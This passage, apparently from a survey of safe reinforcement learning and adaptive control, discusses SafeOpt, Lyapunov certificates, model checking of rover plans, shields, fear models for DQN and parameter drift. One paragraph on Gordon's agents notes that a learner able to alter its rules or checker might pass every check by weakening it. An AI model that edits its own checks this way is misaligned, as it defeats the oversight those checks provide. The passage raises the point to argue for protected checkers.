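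The averaging also assumes that the model's errors at successive steps are independent, which Schneider admitted was false. If the model underestimates the effect of a push, it will probably do so again a moment later, when the state is much the same. Over 16 steps, independent errors of equal size typically add up to about 4 times a single error, because many of them cancel, while identical errors add up to 16 times. The planner may therefore underestimate the danger of long manoeuvres.

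### Caution and probing

Schneider took his approach from dual control, a branch of control theory for systems that learn while they operate. A dual controller's choice of action has three components. The deterministic component favours the action that would be best if the model were perfect. The cautionary component accounts for uncertainty in the model. The probing component favours actions that are worse or riskier now but produce data that will improve control later. Caution and probing tend to conflict, because an action with an uncertain result is often the most informative.

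Schneider's planner uses caution but not probing. It never chooses an action to gather data, and learns only from the states its current best plan visits. That could be why it stopped improving after three runs. The experiment can't show whether the final policy is the best available or a local optimum that never yields the data needed to find a faster one.

Caution alone also seems too weak. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, compared two planners on another simulated cart and pole, with the goal 0.4 units from the end of the rail. The first planner only required its planned states to be safe with high probability. Over eight attempts, repeated six times, it failed in 87.5% of runs when it planned 5 steps ahead, in 10.4% at 10 steps and in 18.7% at 15 steps. The second planner, which never failed,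 allowed an action only if it could find a route from the resulting state back to a region where a backup controller keeps the system safe. Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2021), in *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques*, call this property returnability, and it matters even more in environments that may contain traps.

With 10-step plans, the return route raised the average cost of the final attempt about fourfold, from 164 to 661, but with 15-step plans it added only 7%. These averages leave out failed runs, which makes the cautious planner look better. Koller and colleagues also derived the backup controller from the system's true equations, which an engineer with a real machine wouldn't have.

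### Growing a set of safe settings

Schneider's planner balances danger against cost. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) instead requires every trial to be safe. Its algorithm, SafeOpt, searches for the best of many settings, such as those of a controller, when their scores are unknown and no trial may score below a threshold *h*. Each controller setting amounts to a policy, so the safe region is a set of policies.

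SafeOpt models the scores with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and a standard deviation for every setting, including untried ones. The estimate plus or minus β standard deviations forms a confidence interval, with lower bound ℓ(*x*) and upper bound *u*(*x*) for setting *x*. SafeOpt also needs a number *L*, the most that the score can change per unit of distance between settings. It certifies a new setting *x*′ if some already certified setting *x* satisfies

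ℓ(*x*) − *L* · *d*(*x*, *x*′) ≥ *h*

where *d* is the distance between them. In other words, even if the score at *x* is at the bottom of its interval and falls as steeply as possible on the way to *x*′, it will still not drop below the threshold.

Suppose an engineer is tuning a single dial. The threshold is 0, the score changes by at most 4 per unit, and the engineer knows that a setting of 3 is safe. After some trials there, the confidence interval for its score runs from 5 to 7. A score of at least 5 can't fall below 0 within 5/4 = 1.25 units, so every setting from 1.75 to 4.25 is safe to try. If trials at 4.25 give an interval from 6 to 8, the certified range grows by 1.5 units, to 5.75, but if the interval is from 1 to 2, the range grows by only 0.25 units, to 4.5. The steps get smaller as the scores get closer to the threshold.

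SafeOpt chooses only among certified settings that might be the best, or that could certify new settings if their scores turn out as high as their upper bounds. It tries the one with the widest interval. This brings probing back, but only among settings that have passed the safety test. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler rule that always tries the certified setting with the highest upper bound. On random test functions, the simpler rule sometimes got stuck at a local optimum. It neglected settings near the edge that scored barely above the threshold, so it never extended the certified set.

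Sui and colleagues also describe a more aggressive test, which certifies a setting if its own lower bound clears the threshold. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) uses such a test to tune a four-rotor drone's controller. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) applies it to the settings of a radio network, where a bad trial could cause poor coverage.

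### A pendulum that can always come back

A score for each setting is enough if every trial starts afresh, but in a running machine, an action can lead to a fall several steps later. In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017), Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues therefore identified a region of states from which the current policy provably brings the system back to rest.

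They did this with a Lyapunov function, which gives each state *x* a number *v*(*x*) that is zero at rest and positive everywhere else, much like the energy of a marble in a bowl. If every state with *v* no greater than some level *c* leads to a state with a lower *v*, the system can never leave that region and must eventually come to rest. (Perkins and Barto had earlier used such functions to let an agent learn to switch safely between ready-made controllers.)

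Since the model is uncertain, the next value of *v* has to be lower than the current one even in the worst case. Suppose a state has *v* = 4 and the model predicts that the next state will have *v* = 3, give or take 0.5. The worst case is 3.5, so the state passes. If the uncertainty is 1.2, the worst case is 4.2 and the state fails, although it may pass later, once more data reduce the uncertainty. The algorithm checks a grid of states and requires a small extra margin to cover the states between the grid points.

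The algorithm then repeatedly adjusts the policy, finds the largest level *c* at which every grid state passes, and drives the system to the most uncertain state and action whose worst-case result stays inside the region. The measurement there improves the model, so more states can pass in the next round. If an adjustment makes the region smaller, the algorithm can go back to the previous policy.

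Berkenkamp and colleagues tested this on a simulated pendulum that had to stand upright, with a motor too weak to bring it back upright once it leaned past a certain angle. The initial model had too low a mass and no friction. After 50 data points, the certified region had grown well beyond its initial size but still lay inside the true safe region, and the pendulum never fell during learning. An earlier experiment, in *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (2016), shows why the worst-case check matters. The safe region calculated from an initial model with the wrong mass and friction included states from which the pendulum would fall, while the region learned with uncertainty estimates was conservative.

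The method takes a lot of computation because it checks every point on a grid. With 100 values for each number in the state, a pendulum needs 10,000 checks and a cart with a pole needs 100 million.

### What lies across a gap

These methods don't guarantee the best policy overall. Suppose the score drops below 0 between 6 and 7 on the engineer's dial, then rises to its maximum at 8. As the trials approach 6, the lower bounds sink towards 0 and the certified range stops growing. More trials don't help, because no measurement below 6 can show that settings above 7 are safe. Likewise, the agent confined to behaviours 2 to 4 never found behaviour 8.

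Sui and colleagues therefore judge SafeOpt against the best score that safe steps can reach, and they prove that it gets close to that score with high probability. They add that no algorithm with the same information and accuracy could certify settings beyond the reach of those steps as safe. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) gives a similar proof for systems with several safety constraints. On the random functions, an algorithm with no safety rule found better scores on average than the best that safe steps could reach, but it also tried a number of unsafe settings.

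Newer methods have the same limit. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proves that its algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy, but only among policies connected to the starting set by a continuous path of safe policies. A safety margin can break such a path by ruling out borderline policies, so a smaller margin can sometimes reconnect two safe regions. If the policies in between really are unsafe, the agent needs outside information, such as a safe starting point in the other region, which an expert or a simulator might supply. SafeOpt can start from several points at once.

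### When the assumptions are wrong

All of these guarantees need a safe starting point to extend from. They also need the system to be smooth, which the eleven behaviours are not. Behaviour 4 is worth 8 and behaviour 5 is worth −100, so *L* has to be at least 108. With *L* that large, the value of 10 at behaviour 3 can't certify even the neighbouring behaviours, because 10 − 108 is far below the threshold of 0, and the agent never moves. A designer who had seen only behaviours 2 to 4 might set *L* at 2. SafeOpt would then certify everything within five steps of behaviour 3, including four behaviours worth −100.

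An engineer can't safely estimate *L* by experiment, because the trials would themselves have to be safe. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) make this point in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, but they regard the confidence bounds as the greater difficulty. In theory, β depends on the unknown function's norm, a measure of its size and irregularity. Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive a limit on the norm from the kind of knowledge engineers have. As far as they could establish, every implementation of SafeOpt had instead used a rule of thumb, such as fixing β at 2, 3 or 4. Berkenkamp's and Koller's teams both fixed it at 2 in their experiments, so the full theoretical guarantees don't cover those results.

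Fiedler and colleagues measured what this can do by running SafeOpt 10,000 times on one artificial function:

- With β fixed at 2, 2,862 runs tried an unsafe setting.
- With β calculated from the true norm, to allow failure in at most 1% of runs, none did.
- With β calculated in the same way from a norm that was too low, 1,338 did.

With a common rule of thumb, a method that is supposed to be safe can fail in more than a quarter of runs, though the failure rates would differ on other functions. Guessing high can instead make the intervals so wide that no new setting passes and the search gets stuck.

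Their own remedy bases safety only on *L* and a limit on the measurement error. If both are correct, no trial is unsafe, whatever β is. But they have no proof that this version explores everything within reach, and an engineer still has to know *L*. They also note that SafeOpt is unsuitable when a crash is merely a failed trial.

### Learning on a real car

In 2026 researchers at ETH Zurich tested two such methods on a remote-controlled race car, which has to reach a goal behind a barrier of tyres and receives new commands 60 times a second. The first test, in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), began with a conservative policy trained in a simulator. The algorithm, SOOPER, has a safety budget, which limits the total penalty for unsafe events in a run. Before each action, it adds the penalty so far to a pessimistic forecast of the penalty still to come if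 the conservative policy takes over after that action. With a budget of 10 and 4 already used, the action goes ahead if the forecast is 5, but the conservative policy takes over at once if the forecast is 7.

Between runs, the agent practises in a learned model of the car and its surroundings. A bonus for visiting uncertain states adds the probing that Schneider left out. Each practice run ends where the conservative policy would take over, and the agent is credited only with what that policy would earn from there, so it learns to do better without triggering a takeover. Over five repetitions, the car ended with roughly twice the conservative policy's reward and stayed within the budget throughout. In simulation, SOOPER also stayed within its budget on a cart and pole that it observed only through camera images.

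Vignola and colleagues instead handle uncertainty by drawing a set of different models that are all plausible given the data, and accepting a policy only if it is safe in every one. This also avoids the false assumption in Schneider's averaging, because each model's errors stay consistent throughout a simulated run. In their tests, a version that checked safety only against the average model broke the safety limit on both a simulated pendulum and a cart and pole, much as Schneider's first planner had failed 30 years earlier.

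In three repetitions on the race car, the full method improved on its starting policy and stayed within the limit, while the version that used only the average had higher safety costs. The agent used 45 measurements at a time, compared with four for Schneider's cart. The proof of safety covers Gaussian processes and may require a very large number of sampled models. Vignola and colleagues used a set of neural networks for the car, so that result is evidence that the approach works in practice, but the proof doesn't cover it.

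"Safe" is also a weaker requirement here than it was for the cart and pole. Both methods limit the expected total cost of a run, which Vignola and colleagues measured by the energy the car lost in collisions, so a car that brushes a tyre can still count as safe. Both groups list limits on individual states as future work.

The need for a safe start may be easier to relax. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers humanoid and flying robots, gives a bound on safety violations that holds throughout training if the first policy is safe. If the first policy is unsafe, the violation shrinks to that bound during training, so the robot still has to survive the early runs. The race car methods have a different practical limit, because somebody has to put the car back at the start before each run.

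## Rovers and pendulums that learn only within proved limits

Nobody can reset a rover on Mars after a bad run, so its designers want some assurance of safety before it learns anything. They can try to prove that no change the rover might learn will break a stated rule, or they can recheck the rule after each change, if the check is fast enough for the rover to wait for the result. Either way, the safe region is the set of policies that obey the rule. The designers work out this region from a model of the agent, whereas SafeOpt finds its region trial by trial.

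Gordon (2000) developed this approach at the US Naval Research Laboratory. *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* illustrates it with an imaginary mission. A far rover collects samples and hands them to an intermediary rover, which takes them to a lander that sends data to Earth. Each of the three follows a plan written as a finite-state machine. The plan has a few states, such as "receiving" and "transmitting", and lists the actions available in each. The agent moves between states according to conditions on its own action and what it sees the others do. Learning makes small edits to these plans, for instance when a part fails.

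The mission has two rules. The intermediary must never deliver while the lander is transmitting, and whenever the far rover delivers, the lander must eventually receive. Gordon confirmed that the plans obey both rules with a model checker, a program that searches every combination of states the machines can reach. There are only 12 possible combinations, but she thought most readers couldn't tell from the diagrams whether the plans obeyed the rules.

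### Edits that keep a rule and edits that break it

If the lander's transmitter fails and the lander deletes "transmit" from its plan, the remaining sequences of actions were all possible under the old plan. Every sequence in the old plan obeyed the rules, so the new plan obeys them too. The same reasoning works for any rule about sequences of actions, so nobody has to recheck the new plan.

A different edit breaks the first rule, even though it gives the lander no new action. In the original plan, if the lander transmits while the intermediary is receiving, the lander then moves to its own receiving state. Suppose it learns to stay in its transmitting state instead. The intermediary may have just taken samples from the far rover and moved to its delivering state, where it can only deliver. If the lander then transmits again, it does so while the intermediary is delivering, which the rule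 forbids.

The edit would have kept the rule if all three machines had shared one joint plan. In a joint plan, staying in the same state holds all three in place, so no new combination arises. With separate plans, the lander stays while the rovers move on. Gordon proved which kinds of edit are safe in each situation:

| Edit | "Never" rules | "Eventually" rules |
|---|---|---|
| Delete an arrow or an action, or narrow a condition | Always safe | Always safe |
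| Move a condition to another existing arrow from the same state, or loop it back to that state | Safe in a single plan; separate plans need a recheck | Needs a recheck |
| Move a condition to a new arrow leading elsewhere | Needs a recheck | Needs a recheck |
| Add an arrow or an action, or widen a condition | Needs a recheck | Needs a recheck |

"Eventually" rules are easier to break because an edit can create an endless loop. A lander that pauses forever does nothing forbidden, but it never receives the samples.

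The always-safe edits only remove possibilities, so an agent limited to them can never learn a new sequence of actions. It can also delete too much, because an agent with no possible actions breaks no rule. Gordon noted that the learner must separately check that it hasn't produced a useless plan.

### Rechecking only what changed

For the other edits, the agent has to run the model checker again, and a full check can be slow. Gordon's larger tests used three agents with 45 states each, which gives 91,125 combined states. The table of what happens next, for each combined state and each of 12 joint actions, has 1,093,500 entries. But changing one entry in one agent's plan affects at most 2,025 of those entries.

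Her incremental method recalculates those entries and restarts the search from the combinations they belong to, skipping any that the agents could not reach before. It first follows only the changed action. This is enough because the old plan obeyed the rule, so any new violation must occur at or after the changed step.

Gordon timed this on randomly generated plans, averaging over 30 runs. For "never" rules, recalculating the joint plan took 0.0006 seconds instead of 0.19, and searching it took 0.0005 seconds instead of 0.21, so each step was 300 to 400 times faster. For "eventually" rules, the search was only about twice as fast, because the order of events matters and the program has to revisit states it had already cleared.

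Some edits allow a much simpler test. If the agent widens a condition in a single plan, the only new element is the added action. For a "never" rule, the program checks whether that action is on the forbidden list. For an "eventually" rule, it compares the action with the event that triggers the rule and the response the rule requires. The simpler test took about six millionths of a second, while the full check took 48 minutes, so Gordon reported a half-billion-fold speedup.

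That figure overstates the quick test's advantage. The full check was slow largely because it went on to find every violation, an average of 12,553 per run, and each one triggered another search. In the experiments where edits caused no violations, rebuilding and fully checking plans of the same size took 0.77 seconds. The quick test would still be over 100,000 times faster than that.

No edit that breaks the rule passes the quick test, but some edits that don't break it fail too. A third of the test's results on smaller plans were false alarms, as were half of its results on larger plans. This didn't worry Gordon much, since the agent can try many other edits in the time a full check would take. However, the agent will miss some safe improvements.

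### A pendulum whose energy can only rise

Gordon's agents have to check most of their edits. Perkins and Barto (2002), in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, made checks during learning unnecessary by giving the agent only actions that are safe in any order. Their proof makes no assumption about how the agent chooses, so it applies to an agent that acts at random as well as to one that has learned well.

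The proof uses a Lyapunov function, the energy-like number that Berkenkamp's team used to certify safe states. If every available action lowers this number by at least Δ until the system reaches its goal, an agent that starts at a value of *L* will reach the goal within *L*/Δ steps, rounded up, whichever actions it chooses.

Perkins and Barto's main example is a simulated pendulum that hangs down and has to swing up and balance. Its motor can exert a torque of only 0.225, while gravity exerts up to 1, so the motor has to swing it back and forth. The pendulum's energy is

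*E* = 1 + cos *θ* + ½*ω*²

where *θ* is its angle from upright and *ω* is how fast it turns. The energy is 0 when the pendulum hangs still and 2 when it balances upright. A torque *u* changes the energy at a rate of *ωu*, so pushing in the direction of motion adds energy. Once the energy reaches 2, the motor can switch off and the pendulum will coast to the top.

The Lyapunov function is therefore 2 − *E*, the energy still missing. Perkins and Barto built two controllers that push in the direction the pendulum is moving, one at full strength and one at half strength. Both push more gently near angles where the motor would exactly balance gravity and the pendulum could stall. Every second, the agent chooses one of the two controllers. If each choice added at least 0.05 to the energy, even the worst sequence would bring it from 0 to 2 within 40 seconds. The energy also never exceeds 2, so the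 pendulum can't reach dangerous speeds.

They compared this agent with three that had fewer restrictions. Each agent learned over 20,000 trials, in 25 runs, and took a random action 10% of the time to explore. A test without exploration followed every learning trial and ended after 900 seconds if the pendulum had not reached the top.

| Controllers the agent could choose | Success in first ten tests | Average time in first ten tests | Average time in last 1,000 tests | Longest test |
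|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two that always add energy | 100% | 25 s | 21.0 s | 35 s |
| The same two, plus full torque in either direction | 96% | 71 s | 19.8 s | Timed out |
| Full torque in either direction | 82% | 222 s | 19.5 s | Timed out |
| Full torque in either direction, plus a controller that balances near the top | 50% | 584 s | 18.7 s | Timed out |

The second agent failed some tests even though it had both safe controllers. It could keep choosing the same constant torque, which sends the pendulum round a cycle that never reaches the goal. A guarantee therefore requires removing the bad options as well as providing good ones.

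The restricted agent ended up about 12% slower than the least restricted one. Near the end of each swing the pendulum moves slowly, so pushing with the motion adds little energy. It's better to push against the motion, lose a little energy and turn the pendulum round quickly, but the restricted agent couldn't do that. It did learn to use the weaker controller around the turn, which made it faster than pushing at full strength throughout, at 24.8 seconds.

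This disadvantage appeared only in the tests. In the last 1,000 learning trials, when the agents were still exploring, the restricted agent averaged 21.2 seconds and the least restricted one averaged 22.3. Random actions do less harm when all the available actions are good. The restriction may therefore not worsen the performance of an agent that has to keep exploring while in use.

A simulated robot arm with three joints gave similar results. The restricted agent's average cost in the final tests was 13% higher than the unrestricted agent's, but its highest cost in any single test was 2,412, compared with 244,510 for the unrestricted agent. The guarantee is weaker if random disturbances affect the machine. The agent will then still reach the goal eventually, with probability 1, but there is no proven limit on how long this will take.

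### A planner that learned in use and got worse

The pendulum's designers could name a quantity that must always rise. For many agents, the requirement is only that learning should not destroy existing abilities. People tend to assume that after learning, an agent can still solve every problem it could solve before.

An experiment presented at a 2002 AAAI symposium shows that the assumption can fail. It used Blackbox, a planning program that had done well in competitions and that searches for a sequence of actions to achieve a goal. A learning algorithm called FOIL gave Blackbox rules about which possibilities to skip. When Blackbox learned these rules while working and applied them immediately, it solved far fewer problems.

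The likely reason is that a rule can fit the examples seen so far and still exclude the only solution to a later problem. For example, a parcel delivery planner might learn never to unload a parcel except at its destination. This saves time when one lorry makes the whole trip, but if the parcel has to change lorries, the planner will never find a plan. Nothing dangerous happens, and the problem may simply appear hard.

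The alternative is to let the agent learn offline and test the result before release. Researchers had earlier reported encouraging results with rules of this kind learned from ten or fewer problems with known optimal solutions. Testing can reveal a bad rule in time for the designer to discard it, but it is weaker than proof. If a rule loses 1% of problems, a test on 100 random problems has only about a 63% chance of revealing any loss, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 300 problems. Offline learning also doesn't suit an agent that needs to use what it has just learned, which was the reason for trying the other method.

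Another speaker at the symposium argued that logic-based learning is safer than reinforcement learning because people can analyse what the agent has learned. FOIL is a logic-based method, so the Blackbox result suggests that being able to analyse the rules isn't enough. Readable rules help only if a person or program checks them before the agent acts on them.

### What a proof leaves out

Gordon took her title from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids robots to harm humans. She accepted that this law is too general to check and that designers would have to replace it with specific properties such as "Never delete a user's file". An agent could obey that rule and still overwrite the file with nonsense. A proof applies only to the properties someone has written down, so it may not cover the harms nobody thought of, which are often the ones to worry about.

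Designers can add a rule whenever they discover a new kind of harm, but usually only after the harm has happened. They can also have a program work out the rules. Spears later took part in such work, on planning the use of airspace. In *Inferring and Applying Safety Constraints to Guide an Ensemble of Planners*, Rebguns, Green and colleagues used Bayesian methods to learn flexible safety constraints. This helps when people can't state the rules in full, but proving that an agent obeys a learned rule doesn't ensure safety if the rule is flawed.

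The model can also be wrong. Gordon assumed that each agent correctly observes what the others do. Her method doesn't cover plans with random outcomes. It also doesn't cover rules with time limits, so a rule that a lander must "eventually" receive its samples is satisfied even if they arrive ten years late. Perkins and Barto needed the pendulum's equations to build their controllers. They conceded that a designer who knows the equations could train the agent in a simulator, where safety during learning is not an issue.

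They conjectured in reply that one Lyapunov function may work for a whole class of machines. An agent would then be able to learn safely on its particular machine even if nobody knew that machine's exact properties. Berkenkamp's team and others have since certified safe regions from data. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) extended the idea to systems with random disturbances.

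Scale is probably the hardest problem for model checking. The number of possible combinations of states grows exponentially with the number of agents, so six agents with 45 states each have about 8.3 billion. Engineers had already used special shortcuts to check one system with 10¹²⁰ states. But Gordon pointed out that many such shortcuts work only for certain systems and that none was designed for rechecking after learning. Her incremental search is usually fast, but in the worst case it takes as long as a full search.

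Over her career, Gordon, who later wrote as Diana Spears, moved towards run-time checking, in which a program monitors the agent as it acts. In *Diana Spears on the safety of adaptive agents*, an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, she said that she had always found formal methods "difficult to scale up to complex real-world problems". She still wanted precise guarantees for systems such as aircraft wing controls. But she thought that many other systems need to recover from faults more than they need to be perfect, and she considered self-repair the most important topic for future work.

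Gordon's agents rewrite their own plans, but they can't change the rules, the model checker or the list of safe edits. An agent that could change those might pass every check by weakening it. The guarantee therefore requires either a part of the system that the learner can't change or a proof that any replacement checker is at least as strict as the old one.

### Checking each action before it happens

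A shield checks each action the agent proposes at run time and blocks or replaces any it classifies as unsafe. SOOPER, the method tested on the race car, does this when it hands control to the conservative policy. The agent can have any policy, because the safe region is now a set of states that the shield keeps it from leaving.

For the rovers, a shield would only need to check whether the lander is transmitting, and block the delivery if so. It wouldn't have to search combinations of states. Gordon considered such a check but objected that it doesn't guarantee that the plan still works without the blocked action. For example, after the edit that keeps the lander in its transmitting state, the intermediary might wait forever. The agents could therefore break the "eventually" rule even while the shield enforces the "never" rule.

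Blocking one action at a time is also too late if the danger is several steps ahead. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Black-Box Reachability Analysis* (Selim, Alanwar and colleagues, 2022) presents a safety layer for robots that uses data to estimate which states a robot could reach from its present one. The layer can then reject a plan that leads to a collision before the robot starts to follow it.

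Another way to look ahead is a control barrier function, which measures how much safety margin is left and limits how much of it each step may use. Suppose a component must stay below 100 °C, is now at 90 °C, and may use a fifth of its margin per step. Its temperature can rise by at most 2 °C in this step and, if it does, by at most 1.6 °C in the next, so heating slows as the component nears the limit. Unlike a Lyapunov function, a barrier function doesn't require progress towards a goal, so the learner has more freedom but may never reach one. In *Safe and time-efficient exploration in Reinforcement Learning-based control*, Garg, Silvas and Willems (2025) used a barrier function to keep exploration safe in a vehicle's thermal system.

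These checks still depend on a model, and an uncertain model can make them impossible to satisfy. If the next temperature could be anywhere within 15 °C of the forecast, no action is certain to keep the component below its limit. Most methods assume that a safe backup controller can then take over. The method in *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* instead collects more data during operation until it can find a safe action.

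A designer who has no model can train the shield together with the agent. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments via Adaptive Shielding*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2024) used a neural network that learns to tell safe from unsafe combinations of state and action, and then blocks actions likely to lead to harm. This shield reduced safety violations during training by about half. A learned shield can't prevent every violation, because it needs examples of unsafe behaviour before it can recognise any.

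## Learners that succeed for a long time and then fail

A learner that has had enough examples of danger can later lose what it learned from them. Once it acts carefully, it rarely gets into danger, so its new experience contains almost no such examples. If it keeps learning from that experience, its policy can drift until it is unsafe again. In these cases, the safe region is mostly a set of policies. The agent starts inside this set and sometimes stays there for millions of steps before further learning moves it out.

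### A policy that erases its own warnings

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) explains how an agent can succeed for a long time and then fail. Once the agent learns a policy that avoids catastrophes, states close to a catastrophe become a tiny share of its training data. As it adapts to the rest of the data, its estimates for those rare states can go wrong, and the policy can enter them again. The agent then suffers another catastrophe, learns to avoid it, and the cycle repeats.

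They studied the deep Q-network (DQN), which uses a neural network to estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total future reward from taking action *a* in state *s* and acting as well as possible afterwards. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate. After each step, it moves its estimate towards

*r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

where *r* is the reward it has just received, *s*′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions *a*′ available there, and *γ* is a number up to 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

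A DQN trains on random samples from a replay buffer, which stores its recent experiences. If the buffer holds the last 100,000 steps, then after 100,000 safe steps it contains no catastrophes. A bigger penalty for catastrophes doesn't help, because the penalty disappears along with the example. If the buffer keeps every experience, catastrophes still become a smaller share of the data, but more slowly. Suppose 100 of an agent's first 10,000 steps are dangerous and no later ones are. The dangerous steps fall from 1% of the data to 0.001% after 10 million steps. A random sample of 32 experiences then includes one of them about once in 3,000 updates.

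The missing examples would do no harm if the agent kept a table with a separate entry for each state, since changing one entry doesn't change the others. In a neural network, the same weights produce the estimates for every state, so training on safe states also changes the estimates for dangerous ones. Researchers call it catastrophic forgetting when training on new data destroys what a network learned from old data.

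### A hill with a drop at the top

Lipton and colleagues built a simple test called Adventure Seeker. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1. Each turn it moves 0.01 up or down, plus a random error of about the same size, and earns a reward equal to its position. If it goes past either end, it falls off and the run ends.

The solution is to climb to a point some way below the top and hover there. A player that hovers around 0.9 earns about 0.9 a turn indefinitely. One that starts at 0.5 and always climbs falls off after about 50 turns, with a total of about 37.5. The hovering player earns that much in 42 turns.

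The DQN quickly learned a good policy that avoided the edges, but with further training it began climbing from every position. Lipton and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the reward. In the positions the agent still visited while avoiding the edges, higher was always better. The network probably extended that pattern to the top, where it no longer had counterexamples.

They found much the same with Cart-Pole, a standard version of the cart-and-pole task. The agent pushes the cart left or right and earns 1 for each step that the pole stays up and the cart stays on the screen. A perfect policy never fails, but the DQN settled into a constant rate of catastrophes. Schneider's first planner dropped the pole because it had no data on large angles, whereas the DQN kept dropping it even after plenty of falls.

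### A separate memory for danger

The proposed remedy is a second network, the fear model, which estimates the probability *F*(*s*) that state *s* will lead to a catastrophe within a set number of steps, called the fear radius. After each catastrophe, the program stores the last few states that led to it in a danger buffer and the earlier states of the run in a safe buffer. Every update of the fear model draws half its examples from each buffer, however long ago the last catastrophe was. Since catastrophes are rare, the program has room to keep all the danger examples.

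The DQN then learns from a reduced target:

*r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *λF*(*s*′)

The fear factor *λ* sets the size of the penalty. In Adventure Seeker it was 40, so a state with an even chance of leading to a fall carried a penalty of 20, while the reward was at most 1 per turn. With a fear radius of five steps, every agent with a fear model stopped falling off within 14 runs.

Five steps were too few for Cart-Pole. Some agents survived for millions of steps, but others failed often, because by the time the fear model gave a warning it was too late to save the pole. A radius of 20 worked much better. The method was also tested on three Atari games, with each lost life counted as a catastrophe:

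| Game | Result with the fear model, compared with a plain DQN |
|---|---|
| Seaquest | Higher reward, similar rate of lost lives |
| Asteroids | Higher reward, fewer lost lives |
| Freeway | Rapid improvement, where the plain DQN earned nothing |

So the fear model didn't lower reward in these games. In theory it can, because it also penalises useful visits to risky states. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends a fraction *ε* of its time in the danger zone, an accurate fear model with fear factor *λ* lowers the average reward per step by at most *λε*. With *ε* = 1%, this limit is 0.005 for *λ* = 0.5 and 0.4 for *λ* = 40. A large fear factor is therefore guaranteed to lower reward only slightly only if the best policy almost never enters the danger zone.

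Lipton and colleagues also tried training the DQN more often on its stored catastrophes, but it did no better than the plain DQN. If forgetting were the whole problem, this should have helped. The fear model also warns several steps ahead, and they concluded that this seems to be necessary. Their experiments support the fear model as a remedy better than they support forgetting as the only cause.

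Like a learned shield, the fear model needs catastrophes to learn from, so it can't prevent the first one. Someone also has to label the catastrophes.

### A gain that never stops rising

Control engineers knew of a related failure, called parameter drift, long before deep learning. In adaptive control, a controller adjusts its own settings while it runs, and a small, steady disturbance can keep pushing a setting in one direction.

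Suppose a controller has to hold a state *x* at 0 while a constant disturbance of 1 pushes it upwards. The state changes at rate *u* + 1, where *u* is the control force. The controller sets *u* = −*kx*, and its gain *k* grows at rate *x*², so the further the state is from 0, the faster the controller learns to push harder. *Towards a performance theory of robust adaptive control* (Sanei and French, 2004) discusses this learning rule.

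Without the disturbance, learning stops by itself. If *x* starts at 1 and *k* at 0, the sum *x*² + *k*² stays at 1, so *k* levels off at 1 as *x* goes to 0. With the disturbance, the force has to settle near −1 to cancel it, which leaves *x* close to 1/*k*. Because *x* never quite reaches zero, *k* keeps growing at a rate of about 1/*k*², which makes *k* about the cube root of 3*t*.

| Time (seconds) | Gain *k* | Distance from target *x* |
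|---|---|---|
| 72 | 6 | 0.17 |
| 333 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 1,125 | 15 | 0.07 |
| 2,667 | 20 | 0.05 |

By the only measure the controller uses, it keeps getting better. But suppose the actuator, the part that applies the force, responds with two lags of 0.1 seconds each that the designer left out of the model. For a fixed gain, the state then obeys

0.01*x*‴ + 0.2*x*″ + *x*′ + *kx* = 1

where each prime stands for a rate of change. By a standard stability test, disturbances die out only if 0.2 × 1 is greater than 0.01 × *k*, which means that *k* must be below 20. After about 2,700 seconds, or 45 minutes, the gain passes 20 and the state begins to swing back and forth ever more widely. The swings make *x*² larger, so the gain rises even faster. It can never come down, because *x*² is never negative.

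A smaller disturbance only delays the failure. If it were 0.1 instead of 1, the gain would take about 100 times as long to reach 20, a little over three days. An engineer who tested the controller for a day would find nothing wrong.

Sanei and French proved that the learned parameter also drifts in a class of simple systems with a slightly different learning rule. As long as the state stays bounded and doesn't change too abruptly, any constant disturbance drives the parameter to infinity while the state goes to zero. *Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression Control for Strict-Feedback Systems* (2024) reports a simulation in which a controller performed very well, except that its parameters grew without bound under a persistent disturbance.

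### Caps, dead zones and informative data

One fix is projection, which stops a parameter at the edge of a range chosen in advance. With a cap of 10, the gain in the example stops rising after about 333 seconds, at half the value that makes the loop unstable. The state then stays about 0.1 from its target. The designer has to know roughly where the safe range ends. If the lags were 0.25 seconds each, the loop would become unstable at a gain of 8, and a cap of 10 would not prevent that.

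Another fix is a dead zone, which switches learning off while the error is small enough to come from the disturbance alone. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) recommends it when engineers can't model a disturbance but can put a firm limit on its size. In the example, a dead zone of 0.1 also stops the gain at about 10. But if the disturbance is really 3, the error is about 3/*k*, which is still 0.15 when the gain *k* reaches 20. Learning therefore never switches off, and the loop becomes unstable after about five minutes, which the cap would have prevented.

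The designer therefore needs to know the system to use projection and the disturbance to use a dead zone. Sanei and French compared the two methods by their worst-case performance, measured by the size of the state, the size of the force and how fast the force changes. The dead zone performs better if the designer has set the parameter range far too wide, while projection can perform better if the designer has greatly overestimated the disturbance.

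A third fix lets the parameter leak back towards zero. If the gain *k* grows at rate *x*² − 0.001*k*, it settles at 10, where learning and leakage balance.

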